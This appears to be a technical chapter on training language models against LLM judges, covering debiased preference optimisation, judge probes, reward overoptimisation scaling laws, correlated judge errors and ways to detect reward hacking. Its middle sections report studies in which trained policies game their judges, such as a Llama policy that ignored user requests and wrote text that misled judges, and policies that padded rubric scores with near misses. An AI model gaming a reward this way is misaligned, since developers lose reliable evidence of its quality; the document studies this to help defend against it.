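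A random sample will contain few wrong answers in a rare style, so it is more efficient to take known wrong answers, rewrite them in the suspect style and count how many of the judge's verdicts change. With either method, the developer can test only the features that someone thinks of.

Overall error rates are not enough to correct the reward when the judge's errors are systematic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies the pass-rate correction to each reward R, replacing it with (R − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). For the example judge, an approval becomes 1.17 and a rejection −0.5, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they should if errors are random. But wrong answers in the style the judge favours average 1.08, still more than correct plain answers.

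### Debiased direct preference optimisation

Human labels can correct a training loss without a list of suspect features. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The method needs a large set of pairs labelled by a judge and a smaller set labelled by people.

1. Compute the usual DPO loss on the large set, using the judge's labels.
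2. Have the judge label the human-labelled pairs too. Compute the loss on each of these pairs twice, once with the judge's label and once with the human label, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Multiply each difference by a weight that makes the human-labelled responses representative of the large set, then take the average.
4. Subtract this average from the loss in step 1, and train the policy to minimise the result.

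In symbols, with ℓ for the loss on one pair,

L_debiased = L_AI − average of w·(ℓ_AI label − ℓ_human label)

Suppose every weight is 1 and the loss on the large set is 0.40. On the human-labelled set, the loss is 0.42 with the judge's labels and 0.55 with the human labels. The judge's labels give a loss that is 0.13 lower, so the corrected loss is 0.40 + 0.13 = 0.53. The policy fits the judge's preferences better than people's, so the uncorrected loss made it look better than it was. The correction changes with the policy, so training has to recompute it at each step.

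The approach resembles prediction-powered inference, applied to a loss instead of an accuracy. When the judge and the human agree on a pair, their labels give the same loss, so the pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the correction pushes the policy towards the response the person preferred. This push stays constant as the policy learns, so a large model could overfit a small number of disputed pairs.

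The weight w is a *density ratio*. For each of the two responses, we divide the probability that the model behind the large set would write it by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled set would. Multiplying the two ratios gives w. If each response is twice as likely under the first model, w is 4. Small differences compound over long responses. If every token is 1% more likely under the first model and the two responses total 400 tokens, w is about 54.

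### The identity-preference variant

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When one response nearly always wins, DPO can overfit the labels, and the KL penalty can have too little effect. *Identity preference optimisation* drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the starting model's, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

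In the debiased version by Xia and colleagues, the judge estimates this probability by comparing fresh responses from the policy with responses from the starting model. Weighted human-labelled pairs show how far the judge overstates or understates it. If the judge puts the policy's win rate at 70% and the human labels suggest this is 8 points too high, the corrected estimate is 62%. The weights depend on the current policy, so they change throughout training. In practice, the method clips them to a fixed range.

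This variant has a stronger guarantee. Errors in the judge's probabilities and in the estimated weights enter its error bound only as a product, which is small if either error is small. When judge labels far outnumber human ones, and under further conditions, no standard estimator of the win rate is more precise.

### Most of the experiments tested random errors

For their main tests, Xia and colleagues took preference datasets, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. They also tested a real judge, Qwen3-1.7B, with the larger Qwen3-30B in place of human labelers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The win rates below are comparable only within a row, because the opponent varies by task.

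| Task and source of errors | Before preference training | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random reversals | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random reversals | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, real weaker judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

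When labels were reversed at random, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and true labels on summaries and dialogue. With the real judge, which disagreed with its reference about as often, it closed about 60%. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the real judge is the more relevant test because random reversals don't favor any style that a policy could exploit.

The identity-preference variant gained less with a real judge. On summaries, with two models that agreed on 78% of pairs, it raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, or to 82.4% with extra weight on the human labels. Training on all the reference labels gave 84.3%. When the models generated more varied text, an existing method without the correction reached 74.6%, while the two debiased versions reached 67.8% and 73.1%.

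None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the pairs with true labels, so they don't show how much the judge's labels added. Models scored every comparison, and in both tests with a real judge, the scoring model had also supplied the "human" labels. The experiments are good evidence that the correction works better than mixing the two kinds of label, but weak evidence that it recovers what people want.

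### What the guarantees need, and how training can undo them

The human labels must represent the people whose preferences the developer cares about. The prompts must be representative too, because the weights adjust only for differences in the responses. A human-labelled set of short factual questions cannot correct a judge's errors on requests for legal advice.

The two sets of responses must also overlap. If the style the judge favours appears in the large set but not in the human-labelled one, reweighting cannot show how the judge treats it. With good overlap, an accurate judge makes each human label more useful. In the bound for debiased DPO, a judge that disagrees with people on 25% of pairs makes each human label worth about four.

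Training can break these conditions after the developer has checked them. Liu and colleagues note that optimising a learned reward moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the labelled data, especially those whose learned reward is too high. As the policy drifts, a few human-labelled pairs come to dominate the correction. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 10 have a weight of 90 and the rest have a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 12. Clipping the weights makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias. Collecting new human labels on the current policy's outputs is more reliable.

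Some methods try to handle label errors without trusted labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability ε that each preference label is reversed, based on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the policy favours one. They then reduce the influence of doubtful pairs in training. In the earlier DPO example, a mislabelled pair had about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one. If ε is 0.3 for both pairs, the ratio falls to about two.

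The method was designed for human annotators' mistakes and suits a biased judge less well. It relies on the model learning the general pattern in the labels before it learns the errors, but a judge's consistent preference for long answers is itself a general pattern. The length features also don't record which response won, so although they can mark a pair with a large difference in length as doubtful, they can't represent the judge's tendency to err towards the longer response.

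### Reading preferences from inside the judge

A loss correction does not change the judge's individual labels. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used human labels to produce better labels than the judge's. They studied 64 open-weight evaluators, models whose internals anyone can inspect. For each judge, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the judge's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the two answers) to predict which answer people preferred. Training the probe does not change the judge.

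The adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark pairs a better answer with a worse one that looks better. On these pairs, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, which is below chance. The probes reached 84.6%, but much of that may have come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, while probes trained on shuffled labels got 50.7%. The judges therefore contained some information about which answer was better that their verdicts didn't reflect. This doesn't show that the judges used that information to decide.

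To test the effect on training, Mukherjee and Sitaram took labels for the same pairs from a judge, a probe and humans, then trained small policies by DPO on each set of labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs. RewardBench 2 is another benchmark on which length strongly predicts the right answer.

| Benchmark and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
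|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 3 billion parameters | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |

On LLMBar, the probe closed about 90% of the gap between verdict and human labels for the smaller policy. However, the test had only 80 pairs, and the policy may have partly learned to prefer short answers. The gain was much smaller on RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good.

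To predict whether a probe is worth trying, a developer can train a classifier on length alone and check how well it predicts the human labels. Across eight benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain over the judge's verdicts, and probes were worthwhile when that accuracy exceeded roughly 75%. Probes added almost nothing on two benchmarks where length was uninformative, or when judges scored single answers against a rubric.

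Fine-tuning the judge may be a better use of the same labels than fitting a probe. With 256 human labels, a light form of fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe raised it to 63.4%. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that a probe fitted on one benchmark did badly when applied to another without new labels, so a developer who uses a probe to label a changing policy's outputs needs fresh human labels to keep checking it.

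## What happens when a model is trained hard against its judge

Training against a judge is a search for outputs that the judge scores highly. Some outputs get high scores because they are good, and others because the judge is wrong about them, and training reinforces both kinds.

Selecting answers by a judge's score can make a rare error common. Suppose 199 in 200 of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge gives each of them 8 out of 10. The remaining 1 in 200 are wrong in a way that the judge overrates, and get 10. A developer who checks a random sample will find an error rate of about 0.5%. Now suppose the policy writes ten answers to each question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). The kept answer is wrong about 5% of the time. With 500 answers per question, it is wrong about 92% of the time, although neither the policy nor the judge has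 changed.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the policy itself. At the optimum of the usual objective, with a KL penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(reward gap/β). The gap here is 2 points, so the share of wrong answers rises from 0.5% to 3.6% if β is 1, and to 99% if β is 0.2. A strong penalty limits this rise, but it also holds back real improvement, because it applies to every change in the policy.

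### When the calibration goes out of date

Optimisation also invalidates the error rates a developer measured beforehand. Suppose the weak model, which answers 20% of questions correctly, is trained against the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Training could make the model no more accurate but change its wrong answers until the judge rejects only 10% of them, instead of 70%.

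| | True accuracy | Judge's specificity | Pass rate | Accuracy by the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.7 | 42% | 20% |
| Partway through | 20% | 0.4 | 66% | 60% |
| End of training | 20% | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |

At the end of training, 20% of the model's answers are correct. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so the pass rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.90. The correction formula still uses the old specificity of 0.7 and gives (0.9 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 1.00. The developer would report 100% accuracy, which is even further from the true 20% than the raw pass rate is.

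The confidence interval would not reveal the problem either. With 1,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, it would run from about 90% to 100%, because it accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the judge's error rates. A better formula would not help, since the judge would pass 90% of answers from a perfect model at the old error rates and also from a model with 20% accuracy at the new ones. A few fresh gold labels would distinguish these cases. Among 25 of the trained model's answers, about 20 would be wrong, and the judge would have rejected about 2 of those instead of the expected 14.

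A drop of this size is realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the specificity of a judge without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers got stronger. That study compared different models and did not train one against the judge. Gupta and Joshi know of no direct measurement of how often static tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is probably the study by Wen and colleagues, in which human evaluators approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF.

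### How the gap between proxy and truth grows

Researchers had often noticed that too much optimisation makes a model worse, but few had measured the effect because doing so takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

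The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Two formulas fitted the gold curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and R(d) the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

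Here α describes the early gain and β the damage from over-optimisation, not the penalty weight above. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL of 4, and the gain is gone at d = 4, a KL of 16. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n is roughly 150 answers at the peak and about 24 million when the gain is gone. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

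Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against for longer before the gold score fell. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model. It only made training settle closer to that model, as stopping early would have done. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

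They offer two main explanations for the curves. The first is that random error in the proxy makes part of any gain illusory. If the true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). When error makes up a third of the variance, two-thirds of the apparent gain is real. But random error can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the policy moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping.

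*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the relation between distance and win rate, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

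Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data raises the achievable gain only modestly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises that gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used best-of-n sampling and a related way of reweighting responses, not reinforcement learning.

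Retraining the proxy on the policy's latest outputs should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. However, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the benefit was brief when the proxy learned only numerical scores. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert model it imitated, but the policy over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback did better.

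Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Outputs that also deceived the gold-standard model

Four years later, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to do something very similar. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale adapted the 2022 design for judge models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do partly by imitating the gold-standard model's reasoning.

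The researchers trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already capable assistants. At this stage, the researchers used the gold-standard model only to score the policies' responses to 1,000 separate prompts.

Training against any judge that did not reason led to severe reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold-standard model rose and then fell, much as in 2022. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A KL penalty, which the team tried at four strengths with the largest judge and the Llama policy, did not prevent the fall either.

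The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge stopped doing what users asked and instead produced text that misled judges into giving it high scores. The researchers found this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. Both this judge and the 8-billion-parameter one had seemed to solve the problem because the gold-standard model's scores kept climbing, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

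The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, but a policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2% on them using similar tactics. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

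The gold-standard model's prompt already included an instruction to mark down responses designed to win a high score. The team revised the prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the model remained vulnerable to it.

A developer who compared the judges before training would have had no warning of this. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold-standard model on ordinary responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

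| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no imitation of the gold-standard model | 86.0 | Policies hacked the judge |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

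The judge with the highest agreement (89.3) led to reward hacking and low scores from the gold-standard model, while the judge with the lowest (87.8) led to high scores, even though their agreement differed by only 1.5 points. Even those high scores did not mean that the policy's responses were good.

Agreement fails as a predictor because it describes only the outputs in the test set. The researchers measured it on 738 responses written by other models. If a kind of response makes up 1 in 1,000 outputs, a test set of that size has an almost even chance of containing none. The judge could then be wrong about every such response without lowering its measured agreement, yet training can make that kind of response the policy's usual output.

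The study undermines the practice of choosing a training judge by its agreement score and then relying on another model's score to confirm the result. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. With 1.7-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained on the reasoning judge reached a higher peak and then declined less than the one trained on the non-reasoning judge. Some of the slow early gain with the larger reasoning judges may also have been real.

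### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

In subtler forms of hacking, the policy still attempts the task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied two ways a rubric score can rise without a matching improvement in quality. The judge may credit a response with meeting a criterion it does not meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

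The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each run, a single judge supplied the reward, either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, or the much stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore came from how the judges applied the criteria.

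The most informative measure covered what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

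Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions on the medical criteria were mistaken credits. That figure is not directly comparable with the table, because it covers all decisions and the table covers only new credits. But a developer who knew only the 10% figure would probably not have guessed that nearly two-thirds of the apparent progress would be false by the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions.

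The judges made ordinary mistakes. They credited a response that met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when the response only implied it, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. Each kind made up about a third of the 53,447 mistaken credits. The proportions barely changed during training and were similar for the strong judge, which made about a seventh as many mistakes. Training could therefore produce more of the near misses that the judge already accepted, without having to find an unusual weakness.

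Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, then had the panel compare responses from before and after training. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

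The likely cause is that listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. In the rubrics the team examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and contained more false claims.

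This explanation rests on correlations, and the team did not test it by changing the weights and retraining. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel consists of models, though its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. The panel's preference for the original model is still fairly persuasive, because judges with a length bias usually favour longer answers, and this panel chose the shorter ones.

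### Warning signs in a training log

A training log normally records the reward, the distance from the starting model and samples of the outputs. With some further measurements, a developer can look for the following signs.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises | The policy is learning what the judge rewards | Whether the outputs are better |
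| KL from the starting model grows | The outputs are moving away from those used for calibration | Whether the change is good or bad |
| One style or phrase spreads among high-scoring outputs | A feature that the policy may be exploiting | Whether the feature deserves its reward, or whether another one is spreading unnoticed |
| The training judge's scores pull away from a second judge's | Gains that depend on the training judge | Errors that both judges make |
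| Scores drop when another model rephrases the outputs | How much of the gain depends on wording | Mistakes in the content |
| The policy stops moving closer to its own rubric-guided answers | That training may have stopped helping | Whether the rubric is any good |
| Gold labels on new outputs stop improving | Whether accuracy has stalled, and the judge's current error rates | Failures too rare for the sample |

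The training reward is the least useful sign of when to stop. In the runs with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that it was still at or near its highest point at the end, after the panel's scores had begun to fall. A KL limit that suits one method doesn't carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

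A feature that spreads through a model's outputs during training is easier to interpret when researchers know what to look for. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for responses that contained self-praise or certain words. They dated the start of hacking to the first step where the biased score had diverged from the unbiased one and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and did not appear in the other two.

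Models tended to adopt a feature sooner when it often accompanied good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of the rewarded words appearing were about the same in good and bad answers, and hacking began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and hacking began at step 478. A developer could use the first few dozen steps to estimate which suspect features will spread first, but six runs are weak evidence for a rule.

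Those onset times also show that the absence of early problems is weak evidence that a run will stay sound. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the sudden rise came after 700 steps or more. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge approved or rejected answers to mathematics problems, and 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed. In most of the collapsed runs, the policy ended up submitting empty answers.

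A second judge caught the hacking in the rubric study, but would have missed it in the Meta and Yale study, where the gold-standard model gave high scores to outputs that ignored the task. Benchmarks scored by a model can also miss hacking. Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard than a policy trained without the bias (10.5 versus 8.5), but lower on an instruction-following test (23.7 versus 33.3).

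The rephrasing test needs only a model to rewrite the outputs and another run of the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were reworded. They also advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure called the self-internalisation gap, which needs no outside judge. Given a prompt and the rubric, the policy writes ten responses. The developer then calculates the probability the policy assigns to each response with and without the rubric. These two probabilities converge as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it tracks progress towards the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric leaves out factual accuracy.

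Only the gold labels measure correctness directly. In the stale-calibration example, the pass rate climbs from 42% to 90%, while accuracy, measured with 100 gold labels at each checkpoint, stays at about 20%, give or take 8 points. Saving earlier checkpoints makes such a finding useful, because the best version of the model may come from much earlier in training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, an independent benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

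## Avoiding judges that share the model's errors

A second judge can expose reward hacking only if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the training judge approves. Often it approves them too, because language models learn from similar text and sometimes from each other's outputs, so they make many of the same mistakes. A high score may then show only that the judge and the policy agree. Four common arrangements make an evaluation circular in this way.

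| Arrangement | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| A model judges its own outputs | Mistakes that the model takes for correct answers |
| The judge is from the policy's family, or wrote its training data | How much of the score rewards resemblance to the judge |
| The training judge also scores the test | Reward hacking, since the same outputs fool the judge both times |
| A judge's labels train the next judge | Inherited errors, which look like agreement between two judges |

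### A model trained on its own approvals

An experiment published in July 2026 by a single researcher tested self-rewarding training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question, then judged them without a reference answer. When it approved one answer and rejected another, the two became a preference pair for DPO. Training lasted two rounds of 128 questions. A program then scored the model on 1,319 separate test questions by comparing its answers with the correct numbers. The judge never saw this check, and it played no part in training.

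Over three runs, the judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

With a for accuracy, FPR for the false-approval rate and FNR for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

The gap is largest when the judge approves everything, so it cannot exceed 1 − a. That limit is 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but 80 points for this one. Training widened its gap from 52 points to 74. To produce gaps that large, the judge must have approved at least 65% of wrong answers at the start and at least 92% at the end.

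Judges that had no part in the training also approved many of the wrong answers. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters approved 77% of them. The researcher then tested a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge, which approved an answer only if all three judges did. The panel approved 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% that its strictest member approved alone.

Training with a reward that required approval from all three judges on the panel raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge outside the panel went from approving 56% to 85%, and accuracy didn't change.

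### Why panels fail

A judge that reads a finished answer tends to respond to how plausible it looks, and an answer that looks plausible to one judge usually looks plausible to other judges. Suppose three judges each approve 30% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent. A panel that requires all three to approve lets through 2.7% of wrong answers. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that each judge approves 90% of the time, the panel lets through 73% of them. One change in the policy's writing works on all three judges, so the policy doesn't have to find a separate weakness in each.

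Correlated errors add to the problem, but most of the failure in the GSM8K experiment came from how lenient each judge had become towards the trained model's answers. Three independent judges with the same error rates would still have approved 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%.

Even when nobody trains against them, panels contain less evidence than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

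n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, where independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Many items were ones on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

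Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much in this test. Across the six leading models they studied, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models.

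Small open-weight models made different mistakes from the leading ones. Adding five of them to the six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, so the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel for labelling products in online shops that outperformed each of its members, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Model family did matter in this case. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports improvements of up to 15% from panels, but it measured how consistent the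 verdicts were, and a panel could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Two precautions help keep a panel's evidence from looking stronger than it is. First, the judges should not see one another's scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), random scores presented as earlier evaluations shifted the verdicts of seven out of eight judges, though the test used only 20 texts. Second, developers should count each item once, rather than each vote, when they test whether one system is better than another. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare responses on samples of 100 items from one category. They got a significant result in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each item once.

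### Making the judge answer first

The GSM8K researcher found that requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate worked much better than a panel. This cut the false-approval rate to 1.2%. Telling the judge to solve each problem itself, and to reject the answer if it was uncertain, still left a rate of 71.9%. The policy got about 90 of the 128 test questions wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one mistaken approval.

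With this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge reaches the same wrong answer. If reading the candidate doesn't influence the judge's own solution, the judge's false-approval rate can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong, about 7% here. The ordinary judge had a false-approval rate ten times that limit, so it cannot have been comparing the candidates with its own solutions.

Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well. On all 1,319 test questions, the judge approved about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When the researcher used this version as the training reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The share of wrong answers that the ordinary judge approved on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%.

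Accuracy didn't improve with either reward, or in a control run that rewarded answers that matched the correct numbers. The remedy therefore kept the score from being misleading, but the experiment can't show whether it helps a model learn.

The main experiment was also artificial because the policy had to answer without its usual reasoning. This helps explain why it got only 20% right on problems that the same model could solve 93% of the time as a judge. A policy working at the limit of its ability would probably share more mistakes with a judge of similar strength. Some of the benefit of having the judge solve problems first may also come from extra reasoning. In a repetition with a Gemma policy, that judge could reason at length, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256. The ordinary reward led to hacking in three of the five runs there, so the failure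 isn't inevitable.

All the policies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and one author ran all the experiments. The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, the researcher picked the program that the judge rated highest out of 16 and compared the judge's pass rate with the results of hidden tests. Having the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is also hard to apply to requests such as writing a travel blog post, because they have no single answer for the judge to write down first.

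### Judges related to the policy

A judge from the policy's own model family tends to be less useful than one from another family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions with known answers. They measured how much more accurate the approved answers were than the full set of answers. For the example judge and the weak model, this gain is 23 points (43% against 20%).

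The gain was smallest when a model judged itself, larger when it judged another model in its family, and largest when it judged a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. The gain from self-judging was also small partly because Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of their answers, which left fewer mistakes for a second check to find.

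A judge can also be related to the policy through the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied three cases: the judge and the model that wrote the training answers are the same model, one is descended from the other, or both belong to the same family. The policy may pick up the style of the model that wrote the answers, which the judge then rewards. They call the resulting score inflation *preference leakage*.

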